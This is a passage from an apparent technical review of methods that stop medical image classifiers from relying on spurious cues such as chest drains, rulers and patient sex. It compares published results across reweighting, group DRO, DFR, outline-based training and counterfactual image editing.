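minimise (1/n) Σ_i w_i × ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where w_i = n / (G × n_g) for an image in group g

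In the SIIM-ACR subset, the weights would be:

| Group | Images | Weight of each image | Images kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 1,753 | 0.68 | 266 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 626 | 1.90 | 266 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 266 | 4.47 | 266 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 2,113 | 0.56 | 266 |

All four groups now have the same total weight, so a drain no longer predicts the label. Subsampling achieves the same balance by randomly discarding images until every group is the size of the smallest, which here would remove 78% of the data. Oversampling, which medical papers often call rebalancing, instead repeats images from the smaller groups. A simpler version balances only the diagnoses and needs no cue labels, but it would change nothing here because half of the images already show a pneumothorax.

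A large network can undo the benefit of the weights by memorising the training images, which brings its loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost nothing for the weights to multiply. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) balanced the four groups of Waterbirds during training. After full training, worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, about the same as with ordinary training (68.9%). With early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on the validation images, it was 77.4%.

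### Group DRO

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) doesn't fix the weights in advance. It minimises the loss in whichever group is currently doing worst, as GEORGE does with its clusters. The version by Sagawa and colleagues adds an allowance for small groups:

minimise max_g [ L_g + C / √n_g ]

Here L_g is the average loss in group g, and the developer chooses the constant C. The allowance is larger for smaller groups because a network can easily memorise them, so its training loss there tends to understate its loss on new patients. With C = 1, the allowance is 0.10 for a group of 100 images and 0.01 for a group of 10,000. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at every step and gives each one a weight that grows while that group's loss stays high.

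Memorisation is a problem here too. Delzer and Bender explain that group DRO needs early stopping and strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% with early stopping and 68.5% without it.

Group DRO can also focus training on the wrong group. A group's loss may be high because its cases are hard or its labels are wrong, and the undrained pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 may have both problems.

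### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a first model's mistakes as a substitute for cue labels:

1. Train an ordinary model, usually for a short time.
2. Collect the set E of training images that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model that counts each image in E λ times.

minimise λ × Σ_{i in E} ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

If the first model relies on drains, E should contain many undrained patients with a pneumothorax and drained patients without one. But it will also contain mislabeled images, which then count more than before. If one diagnosis is very rare, the first model may never predict it. E is then every image with that diagnosis, and the method balances the diagnoses without addressing the cue.

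### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that an ordinary network has already learned to recognise the disease but gives the cue too much influence in its last layer. It therefore replaces only that layer:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out images with cue labels, and pick the same number from each group.
3. Freeze the rest of the network and fit a new last layer w to its features h(x):

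minimise Σ_i ℓ(w · h(x_i), y_i) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. The standard version repeats the last step on ten random balanced samples and averages the results.

Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to find out what group DRO improves. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer with DFR raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy to 91.1%, slightly above group DRO's 90.7%. It didn't improve the group DRO network, whose accuracy went down to 89.9%. The ordinary network had evidently learned equally good features for recognising the birds, and group DRO had mostly changed how the last layer used those features.

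A network trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, reached 88.2% on Waterbirds with a new last layer. On chest X-rays, networks consistently improved when the researchers trained them on X-rays first. Results on Waterbirds are therefore a poor guide to how well a pretrained network will work on chest X-rays.

### Removing the cue from the features

Other methods try to stop the cue from reaching the last layer. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts the cue from the features z, and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail:

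minimise L_disease(z) − λ × L_cue(z)

Feature separation splits the features into a part z₁ for the disease and a part z₂ for the cue, and penalises any dependence D between the two parts:

minimise ½ × [L_disease(z₁) + L_cue(z₂)] + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

Common choices for D are distance correlation and mutual information, which are both zero only when the two parts are independent.

Projection is simpler. It finds the direction v in the network's features a that best tracks the cue, then gives every image the same value along it:

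a′ = a − v × (v · (a − a₀))

Here v has length 1, and a₀ is the average feature vector of images without the cue. Projection can make the diagnosis less accurate if the disease also changes the features along v.

These methods run into difficulty when the cue and the diagnosis are correlated. Suppose each is present in half of the training images and the two agree in 95% of the images. A network that recognised both perfectly would produce two sets of features with a correlation of 0.9, and the penalty D would push it away from this correct solution. Balancing the groups first removes the conflict because it makes the cue and the diagnosis independent.

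### Chest drains and other devices

Izmailov and colleagues tested class balancing and DFR on detecting pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, using a DenseNet-121. They calculated one AUC for pneumothorax patients with a chest drain and another for those without a drain, each against the images without a pneumothorax, and reported the lower of the two.

| Training | Lower of the two AUCs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.688 |
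| Ordinary, then DFR | 0.716 |
| Balanced diagnoses | 0.713 |
| Balanced diagnoses, then DFR | 0.725 |

The gains were small, and balancing the diagnoses, which used no drain labels in training, helped almost as much as DFR. The researchers could not balance the groups or use group DRO because the training images had no drain labels.

They also had to change DFR. Their validation set had 300 drained and 204 undrained pneumothoraces, but no images labelled as showing a drain without a pneumothorax. So they fitted the last layer to all 11,218 validation images without balancing the groups, and used the drain labels only to choose λ. Drains still predicted pneumothorax in these data, so some of the gain may come from training on extra images.

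Izmailov and colleagues suggest that relying on drains need not hurt the other groups in this collection, since they knew of no healthy patients in it with a drain. But the drain labels cover only images with a pneumothorax. The SIIM-ACR subset of the collection has 266 patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, and a model that relies on drains would give false alarms for them.

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of cue labels by estimating them from a few examples, then trains a small network on top of a frozen encoder. Its X-ray task is to separate CheXpert images with a pneumothorax from images labelled "No Finding". The cue is the broad "Support Devices" label, which covers more than chest drains.

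To estimate the labels, an expert picks ten images from each of the four groups. The encoder, BiomedCLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers z. The average over the 20 images with a device is μ₁, and the average over the 20 without one is μ₀. Every other image gets the label of the average it resembles more:

estimated label of x = the s for which cos(z(x), μ_s) is larger

With only 40 labelled images, this gave an AUC of 0.973 for devices, but the counts in the paper show that the errors were concentrated in the minority groups. The training and validation images included 690 pneumothoraces without a device, and the procedure put only 307 images in that group, so it must have mislabelled at least 383 of the 690 (56%). It also put 344 images in the group with a device and no finding, which really had 221, so at least 36% of the 344 were mislabelled.

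In the second step, the small network learns to give similar features to images with the same diagnosis and different features to images with different diagnoses. For each image i, the loss is

loss_i = − Σ_k α_k × average over p in set k of log [ exp(cos(h_i, h_p)/τ) / Σ_a exp(cos(h_i, h_a)/τ) ]

where h is the network's output, a runs over all other images in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar images from less similar ones. Every image p has the same diagnosis as image i, and falls into one of three sets:

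| Patient | Cue label | Weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 4 |
| Same | Same | 2 |
| Different | Either | 1 |

The largest weight goes to pairs such as two X-rays of one patient with a pneumothorax, taken before and after the drain went in. Making their features similar should keep the network from relying on the drain. Finally, a logistic regression predicts the diagnosis from the features, with the four groups weighted equally.

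| CheXpert | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0.690 |
| Group weights | 71.0% | 80.0% | 0.888 |
| Just Train Twice | 57.3% | 71.1% | 0.787 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 58.6% | 69.3% | 0.755 |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 80.7% | 0.889 |

The plain classifier is a logistic regression on BiomedCLIP's features, and "group weights" is the same regression with each estimated group weighted equally. The weights alone account for 35.4 of SpurCon's 37.4-point improvement. The remaining two points are uncertain because the smallest test groups have 416 images each, giving a margin of error of about four points either way.

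The table is not a fair test of JTT and DFR, because Nadir and colleagues ran both on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whereas SpurCon and the two regressions used an encoder pretrained on medical images. The difference in encoders may explain some or all of the gap.

The plain classifier's accuracy is also strangely low. When the researchers weighted the test groups by their shares in training, it scored 75.9%, while the version with group weights scored 84.4%. A program that looked only for devices would have been right 97% of the time on the CheXpert training data. Reweighting normally lowers accuracy on the training mix slightly, as it did in their Waterbirds test, from 97.4% to 96.4%. The plain classifier may have fitted the data poorly, or the test patients may have differed from the training patients in other ways. Either would make the weights look more helpful than they are.

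### Rulers beside skin lesions

Nadir and colleagues also tested SpurCon on 32,692 images from ISIC 2020, with rulers as the cue.

| ISIC 2020 | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.0% | 98.2% | 0.863 |
| Group weights | 58.6% | 74.8% | 0.835 |
| Just Train Twice | 51.0% | 91.4% | 0.872 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 26.9% | 61.2% | 0.858 |
| SpurCon | 65.0% | 80.3% | 0.848 |

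The zero in the first row probably has little to do with reliance on rulers. Of the 6,345 test images, 6,230 (98.2%) are benign, and the plain classifier almost certainly labelled every lesion benign because malignant ones were so rare in training. The link between rulers and cancer was also fairly weak, since rulers appeared in 24% of the malignant training and validation images and 13% of the benign ones.

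The plain classifier's AUC was higher than SpurCon's, so it separated malignant lesions from benign ones, but its threshold was much too high. If its scores followed normal distributions of equal spread, a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error would have given it about 78% accuracy on both malignant and benign lesions. Its accuracy in the worst of the four groups might still have been below 78%, but far above zero. Moving the threshold may therefore achieve a large part of the improvement in the table.

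Rulers seem to matter once the groups have equal weight. The worst-group accuracy of 58.6% matches 366 correct answers among the 625 benign test lesions with a ruler. Neither malignant group is the right size to produce that figure, and the average would be lower if the largest group were the worst. The weighted classifier therefore classified 41% of the benign lesions with a ruler as malignant. The Heidelberg scale bars caused the same kind of error.

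The weights also raised the overall share of benign lesions that the classifier flagged from none to about a quarter, and SpurCon raised it to about a fifth. Average accuracy fell from the plain classifier's 98.2% by 23 points with the weights and 18 points with SpurCon, although the plain classifier was no use for detecting melanoma. JTT flagged fewer than 9% of the benign lesions but had a lower worst-group accuracy.

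The comparison between SpurCon and group weights is less certain than the 6.4-point gap suggests. The smallest test group, malignant lesions with a ruler, has only 27 images, so each image changes the group's score by 3.7 points. If SpurCon's 65.0% came from that group, the 95% margin would be about 18 points in either direction. The paper's standard deviation of 3.8 points covers differences between training runs but not chance differences in which patients were in the test set.

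It is also unclear whether the pairs of images from the same patient improved results much on ISIC. On artificial images of stripes and dots, giving extra weight to pairs that differed only in the cue raised worst-group accuracy from about 60% to 81%. On ISIC validation images, raising that weight from 4 to 50,000 changed the result only from 67.5% to 67.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that the method isn't sensitive to its settings. Another possibility is that such pairs were rare, since few patients have two malignant lesions with a ruler beside only one.

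The estimated ruler labels were much worse than the device labels, with an AUC of 0.809, perhaps because a ruler often fills only the edge of the picture. To test how much further error the method could tolerate, Nadir and colleagues made 20% of the labels wrong. Worst-group accuracy fell to 58.9% with the expert's labels and 54.7% with the estimated ones. The 54.7% is below the 58.6% that simple group weights achieved without the added errors.

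### Balancing or separating: patient sex and age

Two recent studies directly compare rebalancing with feature separation. Both use pleural effusion in CheXpert, with the patient's sex or age as the cue. A network can recognise sex from the body's shape, although sex is not a mark on the image like a drain. Because CheXpert records sex, the researchers can precisely control its link with the disease.

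Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, made sex agree with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. They tested each network on the original test set and on one with that link reversed. They also checked how well a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the features meant for the disease; random guessing would score 50%.

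| Training | AUC, original test | AUC, link reversed | Sex read from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing raised the AUC on the reversed test by 0.38. Adding distance correlation raised it by another 0.01, far less than the variation between the five training runs. Distance correlation removed more information about sex from the features, but the rebalanced network apparently made little use of the information that remained. Similarly, an encoder can encode a hospital without the disease classifier relying on it.

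Distance correlation hardly helped without rebalancing. Its penalty may conflict with a strong link in the data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because mutual information worked well without rebalancing. Training with mutual information took 52 minutes, compared with two minutes for rebalancing alone and three for rebalancing with distance correlation.

Feature separation did better on retinal scans, where the researchers added an artificial filter as the cue. On the reversed test, the AUC was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with rebalancing, and 0.98 with rebalancing and distance correlation. Separation may help more when the cue is an image-wide pattern unrelated to anatomy, but one artificial filter is weak evidence for that.

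The benefit of all these methods depends on how strongly the cue is linked to the diagnosis. For the retinal filter, clear gains appeared only when the two agreed in about 90% or more of training images. For sex in CheXpert, some methods already helped at 70% to 85%. An agreement of 70% corresponds to an odds ratio of 5.4, and 90% to one of 81. The natural odds ratio for pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and the NIH collection is 5.5, so many natural links between hospital and diagnosis may be too weak for these methods to make much difference.

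Rebalancing did not lower the AUC on the original test, but sex hardly predicted effusion there. Performance does drop when the test images keep the link from the training data, as in the experiments in *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025). The MIMM-X method separates the disease features from several cues at once by minimising mutual information. One experiment linked both sex and age to effusion in 90% of the training images of each class. Another linked only sex and left age and other lung diseases as they were. The table gives accuracy.

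| Linked cues | Training | Same link as in training | Link reversed | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and age | Ordinary | 82.6% | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Sex and age | Rebalancing | 77.7% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Sex and age | MIMM-X | 86.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Sex only | Ordinary | 85.4% | 57.4% | 71.5% |
| Sex only | Rebalancing | 74.2% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| Sex only | MIMM-X | 81.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |

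When the link stayed as it was in training, rebalancing lowered accuracy by 5 points in the first experiment and 11 in the second. MIMM-X lost less accuracy on this test and matched rebalancing when the link was reversed. MIMM-X probably still used the cues to some extent, although Fay and colleagues conclude that it avoids the shortcuts. Their criterion is that accuracy should not drop when the link reverses, but it dropped by 16 and 12 points with MIMM-X, compared with 7 and 5 with rebalancing.

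In the experiment with sex only, rebalancing mainly moved accuracy from some patients to others. If the link held in 90% of the first test set and 10% of the second, the formula from the two-hospital tests gives the accuracy M in the groups where the cue points to the right diagnosis and R in the minority groups:

| Training | M | R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 53.9% |
| Rebalancing | 74.8% | 68.8% |

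The minority groups gained about 15 points and the other groups lost about 14. When sex and diagnosis were not linked, the two classifiers were equally accurate. Ordinary training was better in any population where sex agreed with the diagnosis more than about 51% of the time. Rebalancing worked better in the experiment with two cues, where it raised accuracy by 12 points on images without the link.

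Fay and colleagues also predicted age group from brain scans, with sex and the source of the scan as cues. MIMM-X was slightly better than rebalancing on the reversed test (82.8% against 81.9%), but rebalancing was better when there was no link (87.3% against 82.6%). Fay and colleagues object that oversampling more than tripled the number of training images in this experiment, which slowed training. Müller and Berens found that rebalancing needed fewer passes through the data, which can offset the slowdown.

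### Hospitals, with very few minority images

All these methods need some images from the minority groups, and a hospital may have only a handful. Delzer and Bender tested this situation on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer. The pink or purple tint of an image indicates which hospital it came from. They used 1,000 images from two hospitals, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and built two versions of the task. In one, each hospital supplied 98% of one class, leaving two minority groups. In the other, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the cancer images came from one, leaving one minority group. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images.

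They ran each method twice, once with the true hospital labels and once with labels from SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis). SpRAy makes a heat map for every image and groups images whose heat maps look alike. A person then decides which cue the images in each group share. The table gives worst-group accuracy on a large, balanced test set.

| Training | Two minority groups, true labels | One minority group, true labels | One minority group, SpRAy labels |
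|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 23.0% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| Group DRO | 53.9% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| Projection | 62.6% | 65.3% | 32.2% |

All three methods helped when they used true labels, but group DRO and projection did worse than no correction when they used SpRAy labels. Nine of the 11 images SpRAy put in the small group of cancer images were correct, but only about two thirds of its hospital labels for healthy tissue were right. On the version with two minority groups, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that happened to cover part of some pictures, and the researchers could not get usable labels. Automatic clustering of the heat maps almost never worked, so they had to draw most of the groups by hand.

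DFR probably did badly because it had only eight images per group. It normally uses held-out images, but the researchers took these from the training set so that every method would have the same data. The network had usually memorised them already, so retraining had almost no errors to correct. On a collection of ovarian follicle images, where DFR had 93 images per group, it raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method they tried.

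Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which edits images to change the classifier's answer, had the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six of the nine tests. A teacher checks whether each edit really changed the diagnosis. If it didn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. However, the teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, which a hospital with so few minority images would not have. On the Camelyon17 task with one minority group, the method also lowered worst-group accuracy, to 36.2%.

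Losing data to balancing matters less in larger collections, but balancing still has a drawback, as NuRD's lower accuracy in the two larger groups showed. *Change is Hard* trained more than 10,000 models on its 12 datasets, including CXRMultisite, and found that existing methods help with some kinds of difference between groups but not others. It also found that raising worst-group accuracy can make other important measures worse.

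### Choosing a model without enough minority images

Each method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training, and developers usually pick those that give the best accuracy over the validation groups. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose that a developer tries 20 settings, and each produces a model that is right 40% of the time in that group. A single model has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If the models' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is

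1 − (1 − 0.4²)²⁰ ≈ 97%

The developer would then probably choose a model with a perfect validation score and a true accuracy of 40%.

Delzer and Bender found that validation scores were consistently too high and, on some datasets, led to the wrong choice of settings. On the follicle images, the projection settings with the best validation score gave an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set, while a variant that differed in one setting would have given 81.1%. For another method, selecting a model with SpRAy labels was little better than picking one at random.

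Waterbirds largely avoids this problem because its validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as its training set. Methods that look reliable on Waterbirds were therefore tuned with far more examples from the rare group than a hospital could usually provide.

*Change is Hard* proposes selecting models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever diagnosis the model handles worse, and reports that this is surprisingly effective. The method needs no cue labels. It would reject a classifier that calls every mole benign, since that classifier scores zero on the malignant class. But it can miss reliance on a cue when the minority groups are small. In the SIIM-ACR subset, the rule "drain means pneumothorax" is right for 74% of the patients with a pneumothorax and 89% of those without, so its worst-class accuracy is 74% even though its worst-group accuracy is zero.

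## Methods that tell the model where the disease or the cue is

Reweighting, group DRO and similar methods learn from images that show the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue. If every patient with a pneumothorax in a hospital's collection has a drain and nobody else does, two of the four groups are empty and these methods have no such images to learn from.

Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* why an outline of the disease still helps in such a collection. A diagnosis label applies "pneumothorax" to the whole image, including the drain. An outline marks only the air, so most of the drain's pixels are labelled negative, and every image with a drain contains evidence that the drain is not the disease.

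Their theory depends on the share of positively labelled pixels that really show disease:

γ = (pixels that show disease) / (pixels labelled positive)

In an artificial image of 40 × 40 pixels with an 8 × 8 patch of disease, a label for the whole image gives γ = 64 / 1,600 = 4%, and an exact outline of the patch gives γ = 100%. Saab and colleagues prove that once γ exceeds 64%, the cue carries less information about the disease as the label becomes more precise, and none when the outline is exact. The proof assumes that the cue and the disease never overlap.

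They tested this on artificial images in which a conspicuous square always accompanied the disease during training. As the labels became more precise, the network did better on images that broke this link. Its features for healthy images with and without the square also became more alike, and their average cosine similarity rose from 0.13 to 0.89.

A named concept can also supply the missing information. If somebody can identify which part of a network's features represents drains, training can penalise the network for using that part, even when drains and pneumothorax always occur together. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Medical Image Classification via Natural Language Concepts*, Yan, Wang and colleagues go further and build the classifier itself on clinical concepts expressed in words.

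### Outlining the disease

Saab and colleagues used 12,047 chest X-rays from the SIIM-ACR dataset, in which radiologists had already outlined the pneumothorax (air around the lung) in 2,669 images. They trained one network on the diagnosis alone, one on rectangular boxes around the air and one on the outlines. They also used 2,594 skin images that Bissoto and colleagues had split so that the links between melanoma and seven cues, including rulers, ink and hair, were reversed in the test set. None of the training methods used cue labels.

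| Training | X-rays, all test images (AUC) | X-rays, two minority groups (AUC) | Skin, links reversed (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.359 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.926 | 0.559 | 0.444 |
| GEORGE | 0.920 | 0.634 | 0.514 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

The middle column compares undrained patients with a pneumothorax and drained patients without one. Under the simple model used earlier for CheXNet, an AUC of 0.455 means that a drain moved the score slightly more than the disease did. Outlines raised this AUC by 0.365 without lowering overall performance.

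The gain is too large to be chance. If drains were as common in the 1,000 test images as in the subset that Li and colleagues counted, the minority groups contained about 58 and 87 images, which gives a margin of error of 7 to 10 points. But some of the gain may come from something other than location. The networks trained on boxes and outlines had a newer encoder than the diagnosis-only network, and Saab and colleagues trained them on randomly altered copies of the images.

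Comparing boxes with outlines is fairer, because those two networks differed only in their labels. Outlines added 0.10 on X-rays and 0.42 on skin images, where boxes did no better than diagnosis labels. The boxes covered about 50% more of the image than the outlines, so more of the cues fell inside them.

Overlap between the cue and the lesion also limited how much the outlines helped. The skin network's performance depended most on hair, gel bubbles and rulers. Hair always crossed the lesion, gel bubbles crossed it in about half of the images that had them, and rulers crossed it in about a fifth. Performance depended least on dark corners, which rarely touched the lesion.

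On X-rays, the outline network still did worse in the minority groups (0.820) than overall (0.933). Saab and colleagues suggest that the tip of the drain often lies in the air, and that the drain's position shows where to look. They also suggest that drained pneumothoraces may be easier to outline, but Li and colleagues later found them harder to outline in the same collection. They think a drain can help a network decide what is in an image but doesn't help it find where the air ends.

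Outlines are expensive to draw. Saab and colleagues estimate that labelling an image takes one click for a diagnosis, two for a box around the disease and about 45 for an outline. At one second per click and $100 an hour, boxes for 10,000 positive images would cost about $280 more than diagnosis labels, and outlines about $12,200 more. These estimates exclude the time spent finding the disease.

Fewer outlines give less protection. With 600 training images, half positive, the AUC in the minority groups was 0.656 with outlines and 0.654 with boxes. Adding a training term that makes the features of diseased pixels more alike raised the AUC with outlines to 0.697. At the prices above, outlining those 300 positive images would add about $370. Drawing boxes on all roughly 2,200 positive training images would add about $60, and these boxes gave a higher AUC (0.720).

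### Detecting the drain as a separate finding

Graf and colleagues' system for finding missed pneumothoraces uses a separate network to detect chest drains, and that network's output is never passed to the air detectors. It can stop alarms about patients who already have a drain, but it can't make the air detectors rely less on drains.

Two of the three air detectors that Graf and colleagues combined were robust to missing drains anyway. One classified a crop of the whole lungs, and the other outlined the air. The third used small patches and did worse without drains.

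| Combination | AUC, all | AUC, drain | AUC, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole crop and outline | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.953 |
| Whole crop, outline and patches | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.948 |

Adding the patches raised the overall score and slightly lowered the score for undrained patients, so a developer who looked only at the first column would have added them. But the test set has only 39 undrained pneumothoraces, so the figures in the last column have a margin of error of about five points.

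The training data may explain the robustness. Graf and colleagues checked report sentences by hand to label 25,173 images, and trained the outlining network on more than 3,000 images with outlined air. Its AUC was slightly higher without drains (0.927) than with them (0.919), which fits Saab and colleagues' results. But the test set has drain counts only for patients with a pneumothorax, so it doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms for patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

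A single network can also learn to detect both drains and pneumothorax. Saab and colleagues cite a system by Seah and colleagues that learned to detect 127 findings, including five types of chest drain, and did no worse on images without drains. The drain labels may have helped, but the system also had far more detailed labels for everything else.

### Penalising attention to the cue

Researchers can mark the cue instead of the disease and train the network not to use it. Rieger and colleagues did this for the coloured plasters in ISIC, which appear only beside benign lesions.

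Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the network's output score for an image x into two parts:

g(x) = β_S(x) + γ_S(x)

Here β_S is the contribution of a chosen region S, such as the plaster, and γ_S is everything else. Training then minimises

Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ Σ_i Σ_S |β_S(x_i) − t_S|

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises any difference between the region's contribution and a target t_S, which is zero for a plaster. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

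A program found the plasters, so nobody had to outline them by hand. It divided each image into patches of similar colour and picked out those that differed strongly from what the paper calls "typical caucasian skin tone". This rule suits the collection, but on darker skin it could mark the skin itself as a plaster.

| Training | AUC, all images | AUC, no plasters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.87 |
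| Ordinary, plaster images removed | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Penalty on pixel gradients | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| CDEP | 0.94 | 0.89 |

CDEP was only 0.01 better than removing the images with plasters, a much simpler remedy. These test images can't show CDEP's main potential benefit, though, because none has a melanoma beside a plaster.

The older penalty on pixel gradients made the network much worse. It limits how much the output changes when single pixels change, and Rieger and colleagues think it can't capture larger patterns such as a plaster. The comparison is weak, though, because memory constraints forced them to use small batches and limited how much they could tune the method.

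Other researchers have penalised models for attending to anything outside the disease. Parmar and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, found that such methods did no better than ordinary training on new kinds of medical images. The penalty suppressed useful information in the background along with the cues. Wider masks that covered every relevant region improved the methods significantly, but the methods beat ordinary training only when they also had more training data.

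The results for outlines are consistent with this. A network that learns to outline air can use the surrounding anatomy to find it, whereas an attention penalty discourages a network from using anything outside the mask.

### Editing the image

An editing program can add or remove a cue without changing the patient's anatomy, which would give X-rays the kind of matched pairs that the Heidelberg group made with ink. Most studies using such edits so far measure how much a model relies on the cue instead of reducing that reliance.

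Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used CheXpert images of healthy patients and patients with pleural effusion. About 91% of the sick patients had a medical device in the image, compared with 9% of the healthy ones. The researchers trained a pair of image generators to turn sick patients into healthy ones and vice versa, until a disease classifier changed its answer. A separate device detector d then scored how much each edit had changed the device:

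Latching score = |d(original) − d(edited)|

The average score was 0.76 for the classifier from ordinary training and 0.22 for the one from group DRO. The editing did not correct anything. The generators would also have tended to remove devices regardless of the classifier, because real healthy images rarely contain them. But that was true for both classifiers, so the difference between the scores probably reflects reliance on devices.

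Newer editors use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images step by step. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, edit an X-ray in three steps:

1. Partly cover the image with noise.
2. Remove the noise gradually, while a drain classifier steers the result towards "drain" or "no drain".
3. In the later steps, find where the edited image differs most from the original, and restore the original everywhere else.

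They trained disease classifiers on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images had the cue, where 50% meant that the cue and the disease were not linked. They then added the cue to test images that lacked it, removed it from those that had it, and measured the average change in the classifier's predicted probability.

| Cue and diagnosis | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
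| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The changes grew with the strength of the link, as they should if the method works. The last column gives an idea of the method's error, because the cue was of little use to those classifiers.

The low figures for drains probably understate how much the model relies on them. Editing a pacemaker changed the steering classifier's output by 0.76 on average, compared with only 0.22 for a drain, so many drain edits may have been incomplete. When drains and pneumothorax were perfectly linked, adding a drain raised the predicted probability of pneumothorax by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, possibly because traces of the drain remained.

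Image-editing models can also learn the spurious link. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) found that an earlier method sometimes removed medical devices when asked to remove only the disease. Their own editor applies the instruction inside an "edit" mask around the air and restores the original image inside a "keep" mask around the drain. The rest of the image can change slightly to fit the edit.

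The result is an X-ray of a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax, one of the two minority groups. A pneumothorax classifier gave false positives on such images because it was detecting the drains. The method assumes that the disease and the cue mostly lie in different places, which is not quite true when the drain's tip sits in the air of the pneumothorax. In October 2026, *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* still warned that an edit can make the requested change and also move a device.

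Weng and colleagues suggest adding edited images to the training set, but didn't test this. The edited images could fill groups that have no images, provided that the edits don't also change the disease.

### Penalising reliance on an internal direction

A cue such as hospital image style has no outline to draw, but it may still correspond to a direction in a network's features. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, add a penalty that discourages the network from changing its output s when its features a move along the cue's direction v:

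penalty = (∇s(a) · v)²

The penalty becomes part of the training loss. It needs only a yes-or-no cue label for each image in a sample.

How closely v matches the cue's effect on the network's features depends on how v is computed. Dreyer and colleagues added artificial cues to images, including a nearly invisible hidden message in skin photographs, and recorded how the features changed. Directions from classifiers trained to detect the cue had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the average change, while a direction based on the correlation between features and cue labels scored above 0.9. With yes-or-no labels, the correlation-based direction points the same way as the difference between the average features with and without the cue.

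In November 2026, Fel and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire applied such penalties to chest drains in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They used 1,152 CheXpert images, each from a different patient. Half had both a pneumothorax and a drain and half had neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. A detector had produced the drain labels, which came from a public split associated with *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. The researchers froze RAD-DINO, an encoder pretrained on X-rays, and trained a linear classifier with weights w on its features.

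For a linear classifier, the penalty is (w · v)², the square of the quantity that defined reliance on the hospital. A very strong penalty forces w · v to zero, which affects the classifier in the same way as removing the direction by projection. As expected, projection and similar methods worked about as well here.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same classifier was trained on group-balanced data. With a direction calculated from drain labels, the penalties closed most of this gap.

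### Letting a language model choose the cue

The researchers then tried to find the direction without telling the method which images had drains:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the encoder's output as 12,288 patterns with only 64 active at a time, and kept the 120 patterns that best separated pneumothorax from the rest.
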